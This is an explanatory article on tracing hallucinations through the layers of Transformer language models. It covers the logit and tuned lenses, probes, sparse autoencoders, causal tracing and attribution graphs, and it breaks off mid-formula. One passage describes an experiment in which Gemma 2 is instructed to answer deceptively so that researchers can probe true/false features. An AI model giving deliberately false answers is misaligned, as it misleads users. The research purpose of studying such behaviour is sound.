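# Tracing hallucinations through the layers of Transformer language models

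## What does it mean to trace a hallucination inside a language model?

A hallucination is a fluent answer from a language model that is false or that the text given to the model does not support. Researchers trace hallucinations to find out where in the network the error arose, which words of the prompt contributed to it, and why the model produced it instead of the right answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal calculations.

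Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) reported in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* that OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "Yes" to the prompt "I am at a concert. I see a bass. Is it a fish?" Most people would answer no, since a bass at a concert is an instrument. The case is convenient to study because the whole answer is one word, which the model produces in a single run through its layers, whereas an error in a long essay can build up over hundreds of such runs.

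### From prompt to answer

OLMo 2, like nearly all current language models, is a decoder-only Transformer, a network that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The prompt here has sixteen tokens if every word and mark gets its own. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers fixed by training. At this point the vector for "bass" is the same in a sentence about guitars as in a sentence about lakes, so the model needs the rest of the prompt to tell the two senses apart.

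That happens in the layers, a stack of similar blocks through which all sixteen vectors pass side by side. Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head calculates weights for that token and every token before it. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. Because attention in a decoder-only model excludes later tokens, the position of "bass" can take in information from "concert", but not the other way round.

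The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function that reduces many of the entries to zero or close to it, and compresses the result to the original length. Bhatia and colleagues review earlier interpretability research that found factual knowledge stored in these blocks.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and this running total at each token position is the residual stream. For a given position, with h(l) standing for the vector after layer l:

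h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

The attention output goes in first, so the MLP block already works on the updated vector. (Real models also rescale the vectors at fixed points, which the formula leaves out.)

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position, here the question mark, to predict the next word. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" determines how much more likely one is than the other. If "Yes" scores one point higher, it is about 2.7 times as likely as "No"; if it scores three points higher, it is about twenty times as likely.

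Because the final vector is a sum, the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is also a sum, apart from the last rescaling. Each component's direct contribution to the gap can therefore be measured. For example, attention in an early layer might push the gap towards "No", and a later MLP block might push it towards "Yes" by a larger amount. These contributions are useful for tracing, but they don't capture a component's full effect, because later layers calculate from what earlier layers have written. A component that adds almost nothing to the gap directly may still have changed what many later components did.

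The order of these steps also matters. A model can get the bass prompt right if the position of "bass" first takes in information from "concert", and the question tokens then take in the musical sense from "bass". But all positions pass through the layers in parallel, so the question tokens may draw on "bass" before its sense is settled. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposed that errors of this sort are race conditions, a computing term for parallel processes that give the wrong result when they finish in the wrong order. On this hypothesis, a later correction at "bass" comes too late to affect the answer. The question mark can also attend to "concert" directly, but only experiments can show whether a model makes good use of that route.

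### Kinds of error and their causes

The bass answer is a context error, meaning that it conflicts with the evidence in the prompt. A factual error conflicts with the facts about the world, as when a model gives the wrong year for a treaty. An answer can be one kind of error without being the other. Lepori and colleagues wrote prompts in which the capital of Egypt had just been renamed from Cairo to Beirut, then asked for the capital's name. A model that still answers "Cairo" makes a context error, even though its answer is factually correct.

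One wrong answer is weak evidence even of a context error. A model that says "Yes" to "Is it a fish?" may have misread "bass", or it may tend to answer "Yes" to any question. Lepori and colleagues therefore asked two questions about each item, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and counted the pair as correct only if the model got both right. Random guessing would get a pair right a quarter of the time. To make the task harder, they also put up to five random Wikipedia sentences around the cue, the sentence that fixes the meaning. Accuracy dropped sharply on all three of their test sets, which covered ambiguous words, renamed capitals and the gender of people in stereotyped professions. The cue was still in the prompt, so the failure was in how the model used it.

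The same wrong answer can have at least three causes. The model may never have learned the fact, because its training text contained too little about it, and so produced something plausible instead. It may have learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from this prompt, in which case another wording might work. Or it may have retrieved the fact, but a competing association outweighed it before the last layer. The remedy depends on the cause. A missing fact calls for more training data, a search tool or a model that outputs "I don't know". If the fact was retrieved but outweighed, changing the internal calculation might correct the answer.

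Researchers can rarely distinguish these histories by looking only at the output. Bhatia and colleagues discuss a prompt describing Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist, for which the model gave "Elon Musk" a far higher probability than the right name. They attribute this to competition from Musk, whom the model associates with phrases about founding several technology companies because they often appear together in training text. They may well be right, but a model that had never learned anything about Ganor would probably also name Musk, so finding Musk ranked first at the last layer is consistent with both explanations. Better evidence for competition would be signs that the right name was a candidate in earlier layers, or that it returns when someone weakens the association with Musk.

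The question is slightly different for context errors because the decisive information is in the prompt. The model may never have learned that "bass" has a musical sense, which seems unlikely for such a common word but is easy to check with an unambiguous question. If the model did learn it, the cue either never reached the position where the answer forms or reached it but was outweighed.

### How often leading models hallucinate

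Factual errors are still common in the strongest models of late 2026, though the measured rate depends heavily on which questions are counted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which for Claude Fable 5.2 comes to more than half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. A model that knows less can still have a low rate if it declines whenever it is unsure. These figures do not cover context errors like the one about the bass.

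Researchers do most tracing on much smaller models, whose weights anyone can download. They have to read the vectors between layers and often overwrite them, and the public interfaces of commercial models normally return only text. Bhatia and colleagues compared explanation methods on four models with between 135 million and about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Lepori and colleagues showed a context error in Gemini, Google's leading model at the time, which first interpreted "bank" as a riverside and a moment later as a financial institution. They did the internal analysis on Gemma 2, Google's open model, mainly in its version with nine billion parameters. Large and small models make similar mistakes, which is some reason to expect similar causes, but not a strong one, because a larger model has more layers and may have more ways for a cue to reach the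 answer.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers can study a hidden state, the vector at some position and layer, in two basic ways. They can observe it, by recording it and working out what information it contains, or they can intervene, by changing it or something that feeds into it and seeing whether the answer changes.

Lepori and colleagues did both on the same problem. They first measured how much attention the later tokens paid to the ambiguous word at each layer of Gemma 2, which was highest in the middle layers. They then applied the unembedding to the last token's vector at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and measured the gap between "yes" and "no". In the early layers, the gap was the same whether the model eventually answered correctly or not. From around layer 20, roughly halfway up, the gap differed between correct and incorrect answers, and the eventual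 answer became readable.

These observations suggest that the model gathers the information it needs in the first half of its layers, but they don't prove it. A token may attend heavily to a word and take nothing from it that affects the answer, and an answer that is readable at layer 20 might still change at layer 30. To test this, the same researchers set the attention from other tokens to the cue to zero, five layers at a time, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again. For the bass prompt, this would mean preventing the rest of the prompt from attending to "I am at a concert" for five layers and leaving everything else in place.

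In the early layers, cutting off the cue lowered accuracy, and cutting off the random Wikipedia sentences raised it. From about halfway up, neither made any difference. The test items were chosen so that the model got about half the pairs right, which let accuracy move in either direction. The interventions stopped mattering at almost exactly the depth where the logit lens began to show the answer, and the two results together are much more convincing than either alone. They support the conclusion that, in these tasks, late layers no longer need access to the cue, though other changes to those layers might still alter the answer.

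Activation patching is a more targeted intervention, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Suppose a researcher runs the bass prompt twice, once with "concert" and once with "lake", on a model that answers both correctly, and the correct answer in the lake run is "Yes". If she copies the vector for "bass" at some layer from the concert run into the lake run and the answer changes to "No", that vector carried enough of the musical sense to change the answer. She can repeat the swap at each layer to find where this effect starts and stops. Rewriting the prompt would show that "concert" matters, but not where in the network it matters.

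Interventions have their own weaknesses. If the cue reaches the answer by two routes, blocking one may change nothing, which makes that route look unimportant even though it is only redundant. An artificial change can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so that the answer changes because the intervention has disrupted the network's normal operation. The result also depends on which change the researcher makes. Bhatia and colleagues measure influence by replacing a word of the prompt with an unrelated one, and they acknowledge that another kind of replacement could alter the size of the effects they report and occasionally the direction. Replacing "concert" with "lake" adds evidence for the fish, whereas replacing it with "corridor" only removes evidence for the instrument, so there is no reason to expect the same measured effect from both.

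### Three claims to test

Tracing would be most useful if three things were true of hallucinations:

1. **There is a commitment layer.** At some identifiable depth the wrong answer takes over for good, and from there on the hallucination is inevitable. Every failed run has some last point at which the right answer was ahead, if it ever was, so finding such a point is not enough. The claim needs evidence that the answer could no longer have changed.
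2. **A causal map can show the model's reasoning.** Researchers can draw a graph of the words and concepts that led to an answer, with links that stand for real influence. Such a map should predict what happens when someone alters one of its elements, including alterations that played no part in drawing it.
3. **Fast and slow pathways are in conflict.** A quick associative route, driven by which words tend to occur together in training text, beats a slower route that works from the evidence in the prompt. For the bass, the habitual link with fish would beat the concert. The claim requires two routes that researchers can separate, so that disabling one leaves the other working. That a strong association won is not sufficient, since a single mechanism that weighs all the evidence together could produce the same outcome.

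Bhatia and colleagues made all three claims in the first version of their paper, in October 2025. In their more cautious revision of March 2026, they define commitment by a score that stays below a threshold, call the maps summaries rather than a full account of the mechanism, and replace the two rival pathways with a drift towards correlated concepts.

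## What can be read from a hidden layer, and does the model use it?

Testing any of these claims requires a way to read hidden states, the vectors passed between layers. Their numbers carry no labels, so researchers use several tools to turn them into words, a probability or a list of concepts. Every tool assumes something about how the model stores information, and if that assumption is wrong, the result can be mistaken for a discovery about the model.

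### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. With W for the unembedding and h(l) for the vector after layer l:

logit lens(l) = W × normalise(h(l))

"Normalise" is the rescaling that the model applies just before its final step. The model computes its real output with the same formula, but from a vector that includes everything the later layers add. The logit lens therefore sets the contribution of the later layers to zero. It outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

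In a toy version of the bass prompt, vectors have only two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rescaling does nothing. The rows of the unembedding are (1, 0) for "Yes", (0, 1) for "No" and (−1, 0.5) for "Maybe". The vector at the final question mark is (1, 2) after layer 10 and (3, 1) after layer 20. Multiplying the matching numbers in a token's row and the vector, then adding the results, gives the token's score, so "Maybe" scores −1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 at layer 10.

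| Token | Score at layer 10 | Probability | Score at layer 20 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 24% | 3 | 88% |
| No | 2 | 67% | 1 | 12% |
| Maybe | 0 | 9% | −2.5 | under 1% |

In the table, the right answer leads at layer 10 and the wrong one leads by layer 20, but this reversal could have nothing to do with this prompt. Suppose the layers after layer 10 add (2, −1) on average, whatever the prompt. Then a vector of (1, 2) at layer 10 normally ends up at (3, 1), where "Yes" leads, and the reversal would be an artefact of setting that average to zero.

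Real models have biases of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the average output of the logit lens with the average final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

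Their remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the vector before decoding it:

tuned lens(l) = W × normalise(A(l) × h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) makes up for what later layers add on average, which in the toy example is (2, −1). The same information can have different coordinates in different layers, and the matrix A(l) corrects for this. Belrose and colleagues fitted both on ordinary text to bring the output at each layer as close as possible to the model's final output. The method assumes that one fixed correction per layer suits every prompt. It predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did. When they removed from the hidden states the directions that most affected the tuned lens, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately, which is some evidence that the lens reads features the model uses.

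A tool fitted to match the final output, such as the tuned lens, predicts that output from the hidden state. If states like the one at layer 10 usually lead to "Yes", the tuned lens will show "Yes" at layer 10, even if the calculation that decides between the answers happens at layer 15.

These problems affect the logit-lens result of Lepori and colleagues. The early layers of Gemma 2 could look the same before right and wrong answers simply because the lens can't read them. The group's blocking experiment doesn't depend on the lens.

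### Probes, Patchscopes and sparse autoencoders

Both lenses are limited to the model's vocabulary. To find out whether a hidden state contains some other information, such as whether the answer is wrong, researchers train a probe. They record hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a classifier. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w × h + b)

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It outputs a probability. The fitted vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe assumes that the property varies along one such direction. It also assumes that the labels are right and that new cases resemble the training cases. With thousands of numbers to choose from, a probe can find patterns by accident, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report both.

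*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a way to have the model describe a hidden state in words. The researcher takes the vector at a chosen position and layer in one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt, which the model then continues. For example, the vector for "bass" from the concert prompt could be inserted at the x in "salmon: a fish; violin: an instrument; x:". The logit lens is a special case of this framework. The method assumes that the model processes an inserted vector in the same way as one it computed there itself. Language models also continue almost any prompt fluently, so a plausible description could come from the second prompt rather than the vector.

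A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. The output is a short list of active features, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate them. The assumption is that the model builds its states from a few reusable directions. The sum is only approximate. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original states, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The information lost in reconstruction may include something that matters for a particular error.

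### What probes find about wrong answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is true, concentrated at the tokens of the answer itself. But probes that worked on one task often did badly on another, which suggests that many probes pick up something more specific to the task than a general marker of false answers.

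Later work has tracked the signal from layer to layer. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions from memory and used GPT-4o to mark each answer right or wrong. They then trained a detector on hidden states from a single layer. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On WebQuestions, which has about 6,000 questions on people, places and other entities, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.877 near layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. This peak is about the same as the AUROC they report for a detector that reads both the question and the answer. With the question alone, before the model had produced a word, the best AUROC was 0.840.

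Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layers discarding information about confidence that the model doesn't need to choose the next token. That's plausible, though the curve only shows that their detector could extract less from those layers. The detector is a small Transformer with millions of parameters, so it can find complicated patterns in a hidden state that no later layer of the model uses. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a linear probe's would be.

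The peak also differs between models. It was near layer 14 of 32 for LLaMA-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 for Gemma-3-4B, with large fluctuations across the layers before it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, fitted a linear probe at every layer of four models and found that the best layers were 10, 14, 15 and 17.

The layer with the strongest signal depends on the kind of error, even in one model. The *DRIFT* experiments concern factual errors. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, looked for context errors in LLaMA-2-7B, which had to answer questions from a passage and say when the passage didn't contain the answer. Their best detector combined all the layers and scored 0.858 on 5,000 held-out answers. The signal was stronger in the deeper layers,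 but in *DRIFT* it peaked below the middle. The methods also differed, since *DRIFT* trained a separate detector for each layer, whereas the passage study compared how much weight a single detector gave each layer. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a probe could find a single "hallucination layer".

*DRIFT* reports more encouraging transfer results than the 2024 work. A detector for layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on one set of questions and tested on another, mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone. But all four sets consist of questions with definite answers that the model must give without looking anything up. Bhatnagar and colleagues also say that their method can't detect errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. It mostly detects that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

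Two other detectors from 2026 use patterns that a probe on a single hidden state would miss. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measured how concentrated each attention head's weights are. A head scores zero if it spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, and log 4 (about 1.39) if it puts all its weight on one of four tokens. A linear probe then uses the scores of all the heads to predict whether the answer is right. Its AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia questions and ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics, depending on the model.

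van Dijk locates the signal mainly in the middle layers, but the evidence for this is slight. Leaving out the middle layers reduced the AUROC on trivia from 0.858 to 0.844, and leaving out the fifty most influential heads raised it to 0.872. The signal seems to be spread over many heads that carry much the same information. These tests also removed heads only from the probe's input. The model still had all its heads when it answered, so the tests can't show which of them contributed to the error.

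Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measured how much the hidden state changes direction from each layer to the next, and gave a small network these changes and a summary of the states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the network reached 75.5% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 63.8% and 66.1% for simple probes at layers 16 and 32. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the best single layer, since layer 32 is the last one and *DRIFT* found that last layers do comparatively badly. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the changes between layers and how much from using a detector larger than the probes. Badu says the results don't show that these changes cause hallucination.

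The attention method's score of about 0.9 on TruthfulQA does not show that it is the better detector, because van Dijk used different models, a multiple-choice version and only 216 examples.

### Detected but not expressed

A model can give an answer even when a detector can tell that it is probably wrong. *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) proposes that this happens because models detect their uncertainty but the information has little effect on the output. Ruscio and Thompson recorded hidden states for factual questions that models usually get right and for questions with no answer, such as those with a false premise. They took the difference between the two averages as an "uncertainty direction". Pushing a hidden state slightly along this direction changed the output no more than pushing it in a random direction did. They attribute this to training, which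 rewards confident next-word prediction but not abstaining.

In March 2026 they reported three interventions on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B:

- They trained a linear probe to recognise uncertain questions and used its output to raise the score of a word such as "unsure". Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama and 99.75% in Qwen.
- They added a large amount of the uncertainty direction to hidden states for factual questions. The output changed in 99.75% of cases in Llama and 89% in Qwen, and Llama fell into repetitive loops more than half the time.
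- They moved the states for uncertain questions towards the region that factual questions occupy. This did not help, and loops became slightly more common in Llama.

The refusals are the most striking result, but the researchers produced them by building a new connection from their probe straight to the word "unsure". Any accurate probe would produce refusals this way if its output were multiplied by a large enough number, so the result doesn't show that the model's own connection between uncertainty and output is broken. The probe may also have learned to recognise the type of question, since questions with false premises differ from ordinary ones in wording as well as in difficulty.

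The second intervention is also hard to interpret because, in a control experiment, large pushes in random directions often had nearly as much effect. In Llama's early layers, pushing along the uncertainty direction changed the top prediction in 98% of cases, compared with 90% for a random direction. In Qwen's late layers, the rates were 16% and 15%. The difference was clearer in Llama's late layers, at 66% and 43%. The uncertainty direction therefore has some effect of its own, but much of the change comes from disturbing the network in any direction.

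In October 2026, Ruscio and Thompson replaced the broad claim about uncertainty with a narrower one about the first token of the answer. The revision, retitled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, distinguishes between whether a tool can read the right token in the middle layers and whether the model's last step ranks it first. They tested eight models on 500 questions about mostly obscure facts. Among the wrong answers, the logit lens picked the right token out of a set of decoys in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 33% to 43% for the tuned reader and 27% to 31% for a trained probe. All three picked out the right token in only 10% to 16% of cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on random labels still found the right token in about 13% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% for the probe trained on real labels. Whether information appears to be "in" a layer therefore depends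 a good deal on the tool and the control.

Ruscio and Thompson also intervened at the last step, raising the right token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in under 1%. The change requires knowing the right answer, so it measures how much support was missing but can't be used to correct hallucinations in practice. Failures in which the right token had been readable were no easier to correct. When they matched cases by how far the right token was behind, the readable ones recovered less often. With the logit lens in Llama 3.1 8B, 75% of the readable cases recovered, compared with 92% of the others.

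The revision also corrects a bug. An earlier submitted version applied the final rescaling twice, which distorted the main measurements and one of the conclusions. The tokens it ranked first matched the model's actual choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, they matched in 96% to 100% of cases.

### When a probe reads something the model does not use

A hidden state contains far more information than the model needs at that moment. Some of it may matter for a later word, and some may be left over from earlier layers. A probe uses whatever predicts its labels, so only an intervention can show whether the model uses the same information.

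Tiwari and colleagues compared the features that align with a probe's direction with those that affect the model's answer, using a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". They then ranked the sparse autoencoder's features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and by how much a small change in each would shift the gap between "True" and "False". Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Chance would give an overlap of less than one, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were still not among those with the largest effect on the answer.

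They then removed features from the hidden state. Removing sixteen features that were on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank, with shared features reversing 12% and probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the answers. Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, and did not make the model more accurate. The experiment tested only lies the model was instructed to tell, so it is not yet known whether the results hold for hallucinations.

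*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether adding or subtracting the probe's direction would correct hallucinations, using six strengths in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. This rules out a simple cure, but correcting an answer is a demanding test of whether the model uses the signal. A direction that means "this answer is probably wrong" doesn't contain the right answer, so pushing along it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The model might still use the same information to hedge or refuse.

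Sometimes the probe has found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined probes that predict a number using ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. This method amplifies noise most along directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. The resulting probe can predict well on recorded states, yet moving a state along the probe's direction can have little of the expected effect. In a toy Transformer, this happened even with every possible example in the training data. Adding a penalty on large weights, and choosing its size by how well interventions worked, largely solved the problem. So when an intervention along one probe's direction fails, the model may still use the same information along another direction.

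Researchers can also misinterpret real information that a probe detects. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B while it reasoned in writing about several candidate answers. Replacing the hidden state from just before the model mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another often changed which candidate it mentioned next. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The state at that position mainly determined the next mention, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as the model's decision. This experiment was exploratory and followed a planned one that had failed.

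In other cases the model clearly does use the signal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) studied how a model judges an answer it has already given. Disabling the hidden state at the last token of the answer, in the early and middle layers, eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring that state in a disrupted run brought the ability back almost completely. Restoring the state just after the answer was also enough to bring it back, but disabling that state alone made no difference, presumably because the model had the same information elsewhere. Information that fails to prevent a wrong answer can still help the model recognise the error when it is asked to judge that answer.

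### The best layer for a probe and the layer of the error

A probe works best where hidden states differ most clearly between right and wrong answers, which can be many layers after the cause of the error. Suppose the question tokens in the bass prompt read from "bass" in layers 5 to 10, before the context word "concert" has clarified its meaning, and the model uses that information to form the answer "Yes" by layer 20. A probe for wrong answers might do best at layer 20, even though the mistake happened in layers 5 to 10.

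The clearest difference can also come before the error. *DRIFT* predicts many failures from the question alone, and *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) also probes the state before the first word of the answer. There is no wrong answer to detect at that stage, so the probe may be responding to an unfamiliar name in the question. Such a name makes an error likely but doesn't determine which wrong answer the model will give.

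*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) compared detecting errors with correcting them in a 32-layer model, using a method that monitors a layer for signs of an error and then steers the model back. Detection was best at layer 14, with an AUROC of 0.718, and dropped to 0.652 at layer 16. But steering at layer 16 gave 44.0% accuracy on the task, against 29.2% at layer 14. The comparison somewhat favours layer 16, because the researchers had prepared their corrections for that layer. Still, it shows that choosing a layer by detection alone can lower task accuracy.

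The most complete mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses comes from image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied Transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions affected the model's count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe read the count accurately from those positions, but changing the vectors had no effect, probably because the position that produces the answer no longer received information from them. A researcher using only probes to find the counting mechanism would have chosen the last layer instead of the middle ones.

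## How is a causal map of an answer built?

A map of how an answer arose needs evidence from interventions, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. A causal map is a graph whose arrows show the measured effect of one element on another. What an arrow measures depends on the method, so two maps of the same answer can look alike but support different conclusions. In causal tracing, an arrow measures how far one hidden state can restore an answer that the researcher has disrupted. In an attribution graph, it measures the direct contribution of one feature to another. In Distributional Semantics Tracing (DST), the method of Bhatia and colleagues, it measures how much replacing a word of the prompt changes the probability of an output word.

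### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which one of the two runs is deliberately damaged. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it to find out where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method uses three runs:

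1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as written, and the researcher records every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation between such vectors, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
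3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the same noise but puts back the clean vector at one position and layer. The later layers then calculate from it as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after the researcher restores one vector. The total effect is 70 percentage points and the vector's indirect effect is 35, so restoring it recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports its traces as the percentage recovered, which makes prompts with different starting probabilities easier to compare.

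Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts and found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only layer 15's output vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

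The researchers also restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and of attention separately. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They restored several neighbouring layers together because a single block adds so little that restoring it alone has hardly any effect. The result therefore applies to a band of layers and can't identify one layer within it.

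A further experiment tested whether MLP blocks mediate the effect. Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no such change. The early vectors therefore affect the answer largely through later MLP blocks.

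Without such blocking, an arrow in a causal trace runs directly from one hidden state to the answer and combines the effects of every route between them. The effects of different states also can't simply be added together. Each vector in the residual stream contains most of the one before it, so restoring layer 15 and restoring layer 16 recover much the same information, and the sum of the indirect effects can be larger than the total effect. A large effect shows only that the vector is enough to recover part of the answer when the subject is obscured, not that the model needs it in an ordinary run.

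Averages over many facts can also hide differences between them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported, and absent for many individual facts. This makes it harder to explain a single hallucination, because the average over 1,000 facts may not hold for the fact involved.

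Meng and colleagues went further and proposed that the middle MLP blocks store the facts. They tested this by changing the weights of one block to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that one block can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored. They conjecture that any middle block could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit would succeed even in blocks that had never held the original fact.

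The method was designed for correct answers, but it can also be used on wrong ones. For the bass prompt, a researcher could treat the mistaken "Yes" as the answer to recover, add noise to "bass" and look for the vectors that restore "Yes". If the model says "Yes" to almost any question, the noise will hardly lower the probability of "Yes", leaving nothing to trace, though that result is still informative. Patching in vectors from a similar prompt that the model answers correctly would instead show where the right reading could still replace the wrong one.

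### Attribution graphs

A causal trace can show that the vector after layer 15 matters, but not what it represents or how the model produced it. Attribution graphs are meant to show both. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a hidden state, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the calculation. It does this through a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x(l) for the vector that enters the block at layer l and a(l)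 for the strengths of the features there:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) × x(l))

predicted MLP output(l) = D(1→l) × a(1) + … + D(l→l) × a(l)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

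Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. On a test set that excluded very easy tokens, the 18-layer model's replacement had the same top prediction as the original in about half the cases. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. They also calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node.

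The local replacement model is guaranteed to reproduce the original model's numbers exactly on that one prompt, even if the transcoder is poor and the error nodes are large. Testing whether the two models work in the same way therefore requires changing something in both and comparing the effects.

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. Because nearly everything in the local replacement model is now fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

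edge(s → t) = strength of s × weight from s to t

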